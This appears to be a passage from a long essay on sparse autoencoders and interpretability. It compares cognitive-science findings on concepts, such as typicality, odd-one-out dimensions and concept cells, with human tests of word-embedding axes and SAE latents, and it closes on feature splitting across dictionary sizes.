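| Duck | feathers (5), flies (4), swims (2), quacks (1) | 12 |
| Penguin | feathers (5), swims (2), walks upright (1), lives on ice (1) | 9 |

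The robin and the penguin have equally many attributes, but more of the other birds share the robin's. In the real data, items whose attributes were more widely shared within their category were rated as more typical, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 across the six categories.

All birds have feathers, but the members of the broad categories Rosch and Mervis studied, such as fruit and vehicles, had almost no attributes in common. In two of the six categories, no attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other four only one did. That attribute was often true of many things outside the category, as "you eat it" is for fruit. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared 2. For fruit the numbers were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis think people feel sure that a category has a common core, even when they can't say what it is, because they are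 probably thinking of its typical members.

The second experiment found that typical members of a category are also less likely to belong to other categories. The third and fourth experiments found the same pattern using pictures of more specific things, such as chairs and cars. A typical car shares more attributes with other cars and fewer with trucks, buses and motorcycles. But these narrower categories did have many attributes common to all their members, so the lack of such attributes is mainly a problem for broad categories.

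Correlations can't show that shared attributes cause typicality, so the last two experiments used invented categories of letter strings. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. The first and last strings have no letter in common, so no letter appears in all six. Students still learned the category, and they made about half as many errors on the two central strings as on the two outer ones. They also recognized the central strings faster and ranked them as more typical. In the final experiment, strings that shared letters with a contrasting category were harder to learn and seemed less typical.

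Category membership can be uncertain. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* describes a study in which people sorted items into categories twice, some weeks apart, and changed their minds about atypical items as much as 25 percent of the time. Adding an option for intermediate cases doesn't make answers more consistent. When people could answer only yes or no, 83 percent of answers stayed the same after a week, compared with 73 percent when they had the third option. With three options, more than 5 percent of answers switched between "definitely yes" and "definitely no".

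Typicality ratings are weaker evidence about mental representation than they seem. Hampton notes that people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though odd numbers have an exact definition. Rival theories explain many of the same findings. In exemplar models, people store individual examples and compare a new item with all of them. In theory-based models, people also use causal knowledge, such as the fact that birds need wings to fly. Rosch called the idea of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" and warned that the ratings constrain theories of representation but don't determine which one is correct. The evidence from letter strings doesn't depend on ratings, though, and it shows that people can learn a category whose members have no common element.

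### Graded is not the same as dense

Typicality effects in human concepts are not evidence against a sparse code, because a representation can be both graded and sparse. A representation is *graded* if its parts vary in strength, and *dense* if many of its parts are active at once. L0 counts the active parts, so it measures only density. For example, a "bird" latent could have an activation of 14 for a robin and 9 for a penguin while nearly all the other latents in a dictionary of 100,000 stayed at zero. That code would be graded and extremely sparse. A code of a thousand on-off units, half of them on, would be dense without being graded.

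Family resemblance categories are harder to capture with sparse latents. Suppose a model represents each letter string as the sum of five letter directions, all perpendicular. An SAE with one latent per letter can reconstruct every string perfectly with an L0 of 5. But JXPHM and QBLFS, which belong to the same category, share no letters and so activate entirely different latents. Someone comparing their active latents would see no connection between the strings, and no latent represents the category.

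The activations still contain the information needed to identify the category. The students had to tell these strings from a second category that used none of the same letters. Adding up the readings for the first category's ten letters gives 5 for every member and 0 for every string in the second category, so one direction separates the two, and a classifier trained on labelled examples could find it. Training doesn't reward the SAE for adding a latent for that direction, because the letter latents already account for the activations. With a bigger dictionary, the SAE might learn a separate latent for each string, like the red-circle latent described earlier, which would be even further from a single latent for the category.

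A real model may well have a furniture feature anyway, because it can predict text containing the word "furniture" better if it represents which objects the word covers. If the model adds a separate direction to its activations whenever one of those objects comes up, an SAE could find it. The lack of a common attribute doesn't settle whether a model does this, so it has to be tested for each category.

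People also prefer a middle level of detail when they categorize things. In the experiments that Rosch reviews, people listed very few attributes for broad categories such as furniture and many more for middle-level ones such as chair, but not significantly more for kitchen chair than for chair. Adults almost always named pictures at the middle level, even though they knew the other names. Rosch explains this by cognitive economy, the principle that a good category system provides the most information for the least effort.

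Rosch's principle of cognitive economy differs from sparsity, despite the resemblance. It favours a modest vocabulary in which every word is informative. An SAE's sparsity penalty applies only to active latents, so the dictionary can grow to millions of entries without adding to the penalty, and the penalty does not favour "chair" over "kitchen chair".

### Dimensions from odd-one-out judgements

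Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, point out that when people list a concept's attributes, they leave out many that most things share and, without a context, miss others, such as the fact that a tomato can be thrown. So the lists look sparse partly because of how people answer the question. Other researchers have chosen 65 attributes in advance and asked people to rate every concept on each, which makes a dense description much more likely.

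Zheng and colleagues used uncaptioned photographs rather than words. Online workers saw three objects at a time, drawn from 1,854 kinds, and picked the one least similar to the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. A tomato might go with lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because both can be thrown. The team collected about 1.45 million judgements, roughly 0.13 percent of all possible triplets.

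In their model, each object $i$ has a list of non-negative numbers $x_{if}$, one for each dimension $f$. The similarity of two objects is

$$S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf},$$

so a dimension counts towards a pair only if both objects have it. The probability that people group $i$ with $j$ and reject $k$ is

$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "red", and a dog is (1, 0), a tomato is (0, 1) and a ladybird is (1, 1). The ladybird has a similarity of 1 to both the dog and the tomato, which have a similarity of 0 to each other. The model then predicts that 42 percent of people will reject the dog as the odd one out, 42 percent the tomato and 16 percent the ladybird. Training adjusts these numbers for each object to make people's actual choices probable, with an L1 penalty on the size of the numbers.

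The fit started with 90 dimensions and ended with 49. It predicted 63.7 percent of choices on new triplets, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. No model could predict every choice, because people disagree. Zheng and colleagues estimated the best possible score, known as the *noise ceiling*, at 67.3 percent, using triplets that at least 20 people had judged. The model covered about nine tenths of the distance from guessing to that ceiling.

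Hebart, Zheng, Pereira and Baker published a fuller analysis in 2020. In a commentary on it, *How the mind sees the world* (2020), Riesenhuber notes that people gave consistent names to most of the 49 dimensions, such as "food-related" or "red". After seeing example images from both ends of a dimension, people could also rate other objects along it, and those ratings predicted which objects would seem similar.

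*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) extended the data to 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people. The model now kept 66 dimensions. Some of the new ones came from splitting old ones, such as a dimension that had mixed "plant-related" with "green". Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.1 percent against ceilings of 67.7 and 68.7 percent. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) applied the method to photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions in more than 1.8 million judgements.

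The ceiling was much higher, about 86 percent, when the same person judged the same triplet twice. This is probably an overestimate, since the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and people may have remembered their answer. Still, the gap suggests that people differ in how they see objects. The 66 dimensions describe the pooled judgements of thousands of people, and any one person's concepts may be organized differently.

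In the 49-dimensional version of the model, the median object had nonzero values on 14 dimensions (range 3 to 29), but Riesenhuber reports that 6 to 11 dimensions per object were enough for 95 to 99 percent of the model's performance. This is good evidence that a short list of properties can capture most of what people use when they compare objects.

It is much weaker evidence that each concept is used rarely. Fourteen of 49 dimensions is 29 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for the Gemma SAE at an L0 of 200. If 14 is also close to the average, a typical dimension applies to more than a quarter of the objects, and an SAE latent that fired that often would count as dense. Some of the difference comes from the task, because people can judge broad similarity without knowing that dogs bark. A vocabulary for everything people know about objects would be far larger, with many rare entries. But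 the dimensions that influence these judgements most are broad ones like "food-related", which apply to many objects.

### How much of the sparsity comes from the fit

One objection to using these results as evidence for sparsity is that Zheng and colleagues expected sparse dimensions and added a penalty to get them. They chose the strength of the penalty by testing values from 0.0070 to 0.0100 on held-out judgements, but they did not test zero, so the comparison could not show whether a penalty was needed at all.

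Similarities don't change when all the objects' vectors rotate together, so better accuracy could not have identified the right dimensions. As with SAEs, the prior has to determine the axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees in the earlier example makes the ladybird (1.41, 0), the dog (0.71, −0.71) and the tomato (0.71, 0.71). Either half of the prior would rule out these axes. The dog now has a negative number, which the model forbids, and the absolute values add up to 4.24 instead of 4, which increases the sparsity penalty.

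Fitting the same judgements with a different prior is one way to test the objection. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this without the L1 penalty in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. Their method finds non-negative vectors whose products reproduce a table of similarities. It chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some entries and testing how well it predicts them. With 35 dimensions, it predicted 63.97 percent of choices correctly, compared with 64.12 percent for the 66-dimensional model. The L1 penalty is evidently not needed for accuracy, and 66 shouldn't be taken as the number of dimensions in the mind.

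But this refit still required the numbers to be non-negative, which Mahner and colleagues say encourages "naturally sparse" dimensions. Non-negative contributions can't cancel, so if two objects have a similarity of zero, every term in the sum must be zero and no dimension can apply to both. With negative numbers allowed, both objects could have nonzero values on every dimension and the terms could still add up to zero. In simulations, the method also recovered known dimensions less accurately as they became more diffuse, so it might miss real dense structure. No published fit of the odd-one-out judgements seems to drop both the penalty and the non-negativity rule. Such a fit would need another way to choose its axes.

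Zheng and colleagues compared their dimensions with dense vectors derived from text and a database of word meanings. The best of these used 300 positive and negative numbers per object. It scored only 49.3 percent on the odd-one-out task, which is unsurprising since it was never fitted to the judgements. It did as well as the sparse dimensions at sorting objects into 23 categories, where both were 84.6 percent accurate, and at predicting which attributes people list for an object.

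A dense code can therefore contain much of the same information. The sparse version has the advantage that people can name its axes, which the sparsity penalty didn't guarantee. So the circularity objection works against the claim that people's minds are sparse, but not against the more modest claim that short, nameable descriptions of objects exist and predict human judgements nearly as well as anything could.

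### Selective neurons and mixed ones

Brain recordings have a problem of their own, because a sparse code of concepts is different from a sparse code of neurons. If one concept is active and its direction is spread over all the neurons in a region, every neuron is active even though the L0 counted in concepts is 1. Conversely, a few active neurons could represent many properties through the particular combination that fires. Firing also uses energy, which gives brains a reason to keep neurons inactive regardless of how concepts are structured.

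The most famous selective neurons are in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region essential for forming new memories. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes for medical reasons. One cell fired for various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all for other people, animals or places. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. Such cells, called *concept cells*, typically respond to 1 to 3 percent of the pictures in an experiment.

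That is strong evidence for sparse activity, and the response to a written name suggests that the cells track something more abstract than appearance. But it is not evidence for one cell per concept. If a person can recognize 10,000 things and a cell responds to 1 percent of them, the cell responds to 100 things. An experiment that showed the person pictures of a hundred different things would find only about one that the cell responds to. The Aniston cell later turned out to also respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

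In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) studied the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. People tended to judge objects as similar when those objects produced similar patterns of activity there, and these patterns predicted people's judgements better than those in early visual cortex did. This result concerns patterns across a whole region, and it doesn't require any single cell to be selective for something a person could name.

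*Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (Contier, Baker and Hebart, 2024) related the odd-one-out dimensions to brain scans. The dimensions predicted the scans better than object categories did. Much of high-level visual cortex responded to mixtures of many dimensions, while the regions known for preferring one category, such as faces, responded to only a few. On this account, specialized regions are at the sparse end of a continuum. But brain scans measure blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons, so a block that responds to a mixture of dimensions could consist of neurons that each respond to only one.

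Recordings from single cells rule out that explanation in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues examined recordings from monkeys that saw two pictures in sequence and then had to either recognize or reproduce the sequence. Many neurons responded to combinations, for example to one picture but only in one version of the task. This is called *mixed selectivity*, and it makes individual neurons very hard to interpret. Yet the population as a whole carried information about each aspect of the task, even after the researchers removed each neuron's average preference for that aspect.

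A small example shows why a brain might want neurons like these. Let $a$ be 1 if the first picture is a cat and 0 if it is a car, and let $b$ be 1 for the recall task and 0 for the recognition task. Suppose the animal should press a lever when exactly one of the two is 1. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ with a threshold can produce this behaviour. If there is also a neuron that fires only when both are 1, its activity is $ab$, and the correct response is simply

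$$a + b - 2ab.$$

Mixed neurons let later neurons compute more functions by adding their inputs. In the monkeys, the number of independent dimensions in the population's activity fell on trials where the animals made mistakes, which suggests that the extra dimensions helped the animals do the task.

Mixed selectivity makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time, but it doesn't conflict with sparse activity. If the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, the mixed neuron fires a quarter of the time and each pure neuron fires half the time. An SAE latent for $ab$ would describe something the brain or the model computes. It could also be named, as "cat during recall", though a long list of such combinations would be tiring to read.

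### Telling examples apart and forming concepts

*The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization–discrimination trade-off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) examines how active mixed neurons should be, using model neurons that combine their inputs at random and fire above a threshold. With a high threshold, few neurons fire and similar inputs produce quite different patterns, which makes the inputs easy to tell apart. With a lower threshold, more neurons fire and two noisy versions of the same input produce more similar patterns, which helps the system treat them as the same. The best level of activity depends on the task, but it was close to 10 percent in all the realistic cases analysed, so the sparsest code was not the best one.

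The hippocampus, part of the medial temporal lobe, may use both dense and sparse activity. One of its regions, CA3, seems to store memories, and information reaches it by two routes. The direct route delivers fairly dense activity in which similar experiences produce similar patterns. The other passes through the dentate gyrus, which makes the patterns sparser and less alike. In *Distinguishing examples while building concepts in hippocampal and artificial networks* (2024), Kang and Toyoizumi proposed a reason for having both routes. Their model of CA3 stores every experience in both forms. Dense patterns from related experiences share many active neurons, so each new experience strengthens the same connections, and the memories gradually merge into a general concept. Sparse patterns barely overlap, so they remain separate memories of particular examples.

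As the model predicted, recordings from rats showed that CA3 cells that respond to particular places distinguished between places more sharply during the phases of a brain rhythm when activity was sparser. People can both learn what examples have in common and remember individual examples. After learning to sort distorted versions of dot patterns, they classify the undistorted originals, which they have never seen, better than they classify new distortions. They do slightly better still on the distortions they trained on, so they also retain information about the examples.

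The model links concepts with dense activity, but concept cells in the same part of the brain fire sparsely. The two findings may be compatible, because a cell that responds to an individual such as Jennifer Aniston has to both generalize across many photographs of her and distinguish her from thousands of other people. A broad category like furniture, whose members share few or no attributes, would test more directly whether general concepts need dense activity.

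Kang and Toyoizumi's result undermines one argument for sparsity, that a brain's most general concepts must be in its sparsest activity. But the result doesn't transfer directly to SAEs. The patterns they describe are sparse across neurons and stay distinct because the dentate gyrus scrambles them, whereas an SAE is meant to find recurring parts.

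## Whether people understand sparse features better

Research on human concepts suggests that short, nameable descriptions of objects exist, but it doesn't show that people understand a sparse description of a model better than a dense one. Testing that requires experiments with human participants. Most such experiments test whether a person can tell what a single unit represents. Fewer test whether the full list of active units matches how people group things, or whether a short explanation helps people perform a task.

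### Finding the intruder

The oldest of these tests uses word embeddings. In *word intrusion*, an experimenter picks one dimension of an embedding and takes the four words with the highest values on it. The experimenter then adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the lower half on that dimension but in the top 10 percent on another. People see the five words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong, so guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. In one item, the intruder was "identity" among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". If a dimension stands for something recognizable, the intruder is easy to spot.

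Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used the word intrusion test in 2012 to argue for sparse, non-negative embeddings. In 2015, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues applied sparse coding with an L1 penalty to four existing sets of word vectors (*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*). In one set, this turned 300 numbers per word into 3,000, of which 91 percent were zero. Three judges found the intruder 57 percent of the time with the dense vectors and 71 percent with the sparse ones.

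Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues ran a larger test in *SPINE* (2017). They trained SPINE, an early sparse autoencoder with 1,000 latents, on two standard sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec. They also ran Faruqui and colleagues' method on the same vectors with the same number of dimensions. For each code, online workers judged 300 randomly chosen dimensions. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The table gives the percentage of intruders the workers found.

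| Starting vectors | Original, dense | Faruqui and colleagues' sparse code | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23 | 28 | 68 |
| word2vec | 26 | 42 | 75 |

Sparse codes scored higher than dense vectors in both studies, but the scores differed widely between the two. Dense vectors scored 57 percent in the first study and barely above guessing in the second, while the 2015 sparse code scored 71 percent in the first and 28 and 42 percent in the second. This is probably partly because Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions of each code that varied most across words.

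SPINE beat the older sparse code, from 2015, by 33 to 40 points, while the older code beat the dense vectors by only 5 to 16. Extra sparsity probably doesn't explain SPINE's lead. Its training target allows up to about 150 of the 1,000 latents to be active for a word, while the older code would have about 100 active if it stayed as sparse as in its own paper. A more likely explanation is that Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic score for how well each latent's top words go together, which is nearly what the intrusion test measures. Faruqui and colleagues chose the older code's settings for accuracy on word similarity.

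Readability also came at a price. With 2,000 or more latents, SPINE's dimensions became more coherent, but its performance on practical tasks dropped severely.

### Readable axes without a sparsity penalty

Dense vectors are a weak baseline in this test. Word2vec training leaves the vectors free to rotate together, so there is no reason to expect the original axes to be meaningful. A fairer test would first choose good axes for the dense vectors, without adding dimensions or penalizing activity.

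*Independent component analysis* (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals such as several voices in one recording, can do this. It rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, then searches for the directions along which the values are least like a bell curve. Mixing independent signals tends to make them more like a bell curve, so these directions are probably unmixed. A property that a few words have strongly and the rest lack is very unlike a bell curve, but so is one that is +1 for half the vocabulary and −1 for the other half. ICA can therefore find dense axes as well as sparse ones. In the earlier example of two features that are always +1 or −1, it would find the true axes, whereas a preference for sparse descriptions leads to the diagonals.

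In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), Musil and Mareček ran ICA on 512-dimensional word2vec vectors. Human annotators found the intruder in 42 percent of tests on the ICA components and 31 percent of tests on the original dimensions. Musil and Mareček put the highest attainable score at about 50 percent, because they tested both ends of every component and usually only one end means anything. They also gave the test to GPT-3.5, which found 46 percent of the intruders for ICA, 28 percent for the original dimensions and 27 percent for principal components. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) and *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) used automatic versions of the test and also found ICA axes more coherent than principal components.

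So readable axes don't require a sparsity penalty or a larger dictionary. But the axes ICA found were nearly sparse. On a typical component, most words had values close to zero, and a small group had values far from zero on one side. This is better evidence for sparse structure in word meanings than a high score for a code produced with a sparsity penalty, because ICA doesn't require its axes to have this shape.

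Not all of the components were useful. One grouped the surnames of famous people called David. It is easy to name, but it probably reflects the news articles in the training text. ICA also can't return more components than the data have dimensions, so it can't replace an SAE if a model stores its features in superposition.

### Ratings of SAE latents

The best-known human test of SAE latents is in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One author scored random samples of latents and of the language model's own neurons without knowing which were which. The score, out of 14, depended on the rater's confidence in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted the examples and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The examples came from the whole range of a unit's activity, which is a stricter test than looking at its four top words. The median latent scored 12, while the median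 neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

That is a large difference, even allowing for a single rater and a one-layer model. But it compares an SAE's directions with the neurons' directions, not with directions chosen by another method, and the neurons are bound to be mixtures of features if the model uses superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared SAE latents with ICA and principal components, and the SAE latents scored higher, though the scores came from a language model instead of people. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later used human raters, but they compared types of SAE with one another. Latents can also be readable because of the text alone, as in the random networks of Heap and colleagues.

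A recognizable set of top examples can also mislead. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) gave the odd-one-out task to VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. In each set of three images, they paired the two with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's odd one out. They then fitted sparse, non-negative dimensions to 20 million of these choices and, separately, to the human choices in THINGS-data. The fits needed 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

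Two raters who didn't know where each dimension came from found the network's dimensions less interpretable than the human ones. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, such as whether something is food. More of the network's dimensions were about appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed appearance with meaning. The same sparsity prior shaped both sets, so sparsity can't explain the difference.

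Many of the network's dimensions had an obvious label, and images generated to maximize a dimension usually fitted its label. But comparing the network's dimensions with the closest human dimensions revealed exceptions. The network's "animal" dimension had very low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages and mesh. Someone who saw only the top images would confidently label it "animal" and be wrong about when it is active.

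This kind of mismatch can come from the model itself, and then a better decomposition won't remove it. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model that placed lizards close to some plants because of their colour, texture or background. Further training on simulated human judgements raised its agreement with people on broad distinctions from 36 to 66 percent. In a faithful SAE of the original model, lizards and those plants should share latents, even if that looks odd to a person.

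### Whether lists of latents match human categories

Someone who uses an SAE reads lists of active latents, so both the individual latents and the lists as a whole need to make sense. One test is whether things that people put in the same category have similar lists.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared dense representations with human categories in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitized ratings from three 1970s psychology studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with embeddings from more than 40 language models. They grouped the items by the similarity of their embeddings and scored agreement with the human categories from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

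The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how similar each was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best matched people's typicality ratings less well than the input embeddings did.

They also conclude, less convincingly, that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their measure of efficiency gives better scores to clusters that are tight in the model's own embedding space. This favors the models' clusters, because an algorithm made them tight in that space, while the human categories come from people who never saw it.

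In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated both tests with SAEs. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on the word. The similarity of two words was the number of latents they shared, divided by the number active on either. For example, if "robin" and "sparrow" each activate 20 latents and share 12, their similarity is 12/28, or 0.43.

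The table shows agreement with human categories at the best layer for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. The SAEs came in two dictionary sizes, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and the table gives the better result.

| Model | Dense activations | SAE with a target L0 of 60–150 | SAE with a target L0 of 10–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.415 |
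| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.376 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 | 0.385 |

Bolik and colleagues conclude that lists of latents match human categories no better than dense activations do. Their main text reports the smallest model, where the dense activations scored higher. The best SAE scored slightly higher in the three largest Gemma models, while the dense activations scored 0.02 to 0.13 higher in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Overall the scores are close, and the differences are small compared with the effect of method. For the input embeddings of language models, Shani and colleagues report an average agreement of about 0.45, while Bolik and colleagues found about 0.1 using the same items and a different clustering algorithm.

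The effect of sparsity is more consistent. For all five Gemma models and both dictionary sizes, the SAE with the higher L0 matched human categories better, by 0.06 on average. If sparser descriptions were closer to human concepts, the SAE with the lower L0 should have matched better. This may be because, when each word has only about 15 active latents, two related words may share just one or two, so a single accidental match changes their similarity a lot. An L0 of 10 to 20 is also far below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for Gemma 2 2B, so the sparser SAEs may have learned latents that mix features.

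The overlap of active latents had almost no correlation with people's typicality ratings in most categories. Dense activations did about as badly, so this isn't a failure of sparsity in particular. The overlap measure also leaves out how strongly each latent fires, so it would miss the typicality order in a graded "bird" latent like the one described earlier.

Comparing items with the category's name is also a narrow test. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members of a category share more attributes with the other members, and an on-off list of attributes could capture this. Adding up a robin's overlap with every other bird would test their account more directly than measuring its overlap with the word "bird".

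### Adding an adjective

Someone reading the latents for "yellow shovel" might expect to find the ones for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this by giving about 200 nouns up to five compatible adjectives each, such as colours, sizes and conditions. They looked only at the latents active on the noun itself, and counted how many of the original ones disappeared when the adjectives were added.

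Typically, between 20 and 60 percent of the original latents dropped out, and the share rose with more adjectives. Some loss is unavoidable in an SAE with a TopK rule. If $k$ is 32 and the adjective activates 8 new latents, 8 of the original 32, or a quarter, must drop out. But the Gemma SAEs also lost many latents, even though they have no fixed number of active ones.

SAEs don't always behave this way. Using artificial activations with known features, Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active when two features were both present to the combined set of latents active for each feature alone. In wide enough SAEs, the two sets were nearly the same. Something about real activations, or about SAEs trained on them, causes the different behavior.

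They looked for the cause in several ways. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been detectable in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the model may have already used that information. Most of these latents had a reading near zero when they disappeared, which suggests that their direction had faded from the activation rather than been cancelled by the adjective. More specific latents could also have taken over from general ones, but the Gemma SAEs, which were trained with a method designed to reduce such takeovers, showed the same broad trends as the others.

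The expectation is questionable. Bolik and colleagues describe a mismatch with human judgement, but they compared the latents with an assumption about what should stay the same, not with people's ratings. A language model also has to track grammar and predict the next word, so a latent for "noun directly after an article" should switch off when "a shovel" becomes "a yellow shovel". Losing that latent is not evidence about how the model represents shovels. Counting the latents that change when "a" becomes "the" would help, because that change hardly affects the object described.

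A latent's absence from the list for "yellow shovel" doesn't mean the model has stopped treating the object as a shovel. Even if every latent has a good label, the reader needs to know which changes in the list reflect meaning and which reflect position in the sentence.

### Whether short explanations help people

The practical argument for sparsity is that people can use short explanations. Experiments with much simpler models support part of this argument. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a formula that used either two or eight properties of the apartment. Some participants saw the formula's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The experiments had 3,800 participants in total.

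People who saw the weights of the two-property formula were best at predicting its output, but they were no more inclined to follow it. When the formula's output for an unusual apartment was far off, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the error than people who couldn't, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

Predicting a model's output and catching its errors are therefore different skills, and an explanation can improve one while harming the other. This matters for safety work, where the aim is often to notice that a model is about to do something wrong.

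In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people explanations written as sets of logical rules and asked them to work out or check the answers. Longer rule sets slowed people down, but rules that defined new concepts slowed them down more. Accuracy changed much less than speed.

For an SAE, L0 measures only how many latents are active. A label such as "surnames of people called David" is a new concept that the reader has to learn, and a dictionary may contain millions of them. Ten unfamiliar latents could easily take more effort to understand than thirty familiar ones. These experiments also used only a handful of properties or rules, far fewer than the number of latents active on a typical token. A comparable test for SAEs would vary L0 and the familiarity of the labels, and would measure how often people catch a model's mistakes as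 well as how well they predict its answers.

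## What happens to features as dictionaries grow

The number of labels a reader has to learn depends on the size of the dictionary, which a researcher chooses before training. A bigger dictionary adds rarer concepts, but it often also changes the concepts that a smaller one had found, so the choice of size affects more than coverage.

### One latent becomes several

In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues described it in 2023. One of their SAEs had a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of characters. In a larger SAE, three latents covered the same text, with one firing on letters, one on digits and one on strings that encode ordinary text. Similarly, smaller SAEs had latents for mathematical text in general, and larger ones had latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

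Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tracked an exactly defined concept, words that begin with "a", through SAEs of increasing size. In an SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for this concept fired on 88 to 100 percent of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the best latent still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24 to 39 percent of the words in each of the other three groups. Those groups now had their own latents, each firing on 78 to 89 percent of its group.

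Splitting can hide a feature the model uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model's behaviour depends on punctuation in general, the larger dictionary no longer has a latent for the relevant feature.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a model's "true features". Splitting is compatible with that idea in two opposite ways. The narrow latents may be the real features, which the small SAE merged because it had too few latents to separate them. Or the broad latent may be real, and the large SAE may have combined it with other features so that fewer latents are active at once, as with the red-circle latent described earlier. The labels can't be used to decide between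 these explanations, because broad and narrow latents can be equally easy to interpret.

There may also be no correct level of detail. K-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups, returns as many groups as the user requests, so the number of groups isn't a discovery about the data. If SAEs work the same way, whether a model "has a feature" for something depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

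### Moving latents between SAEs and taking them apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (the units can't be broken into smaller parts). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 small.

Their first method, *stitching*, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Suppose an activation contains a feature with strength 1. If the small SAE has no latent for it, adding one removes that part of the error. If the small SAE already reconstructs the feature, a second copy brings the total to 2 and introduces an error. So a fall in the error means the added latent carries new information, and a rise means it duplicates something.

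Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by direction. They called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. This predicted fairly well whether adding the latent to the smaller SAE would help. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of these, which fired on the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart among the smallest SAE's 768 latents.

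Adding all 657 novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. The full 1,536-latent SAE had 18 percent lower error than the smallest SAE, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. Swapping the remaining latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE accounted for the rest and also lowered the L0 on average. The method also worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with a lower similarity threshold.

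The novel latents show that small SAEs are incomplete, but there could still be a single correct list of features, with each SAE containing part of it. The swapped latents are harder to reconcile with that idea because some of them resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

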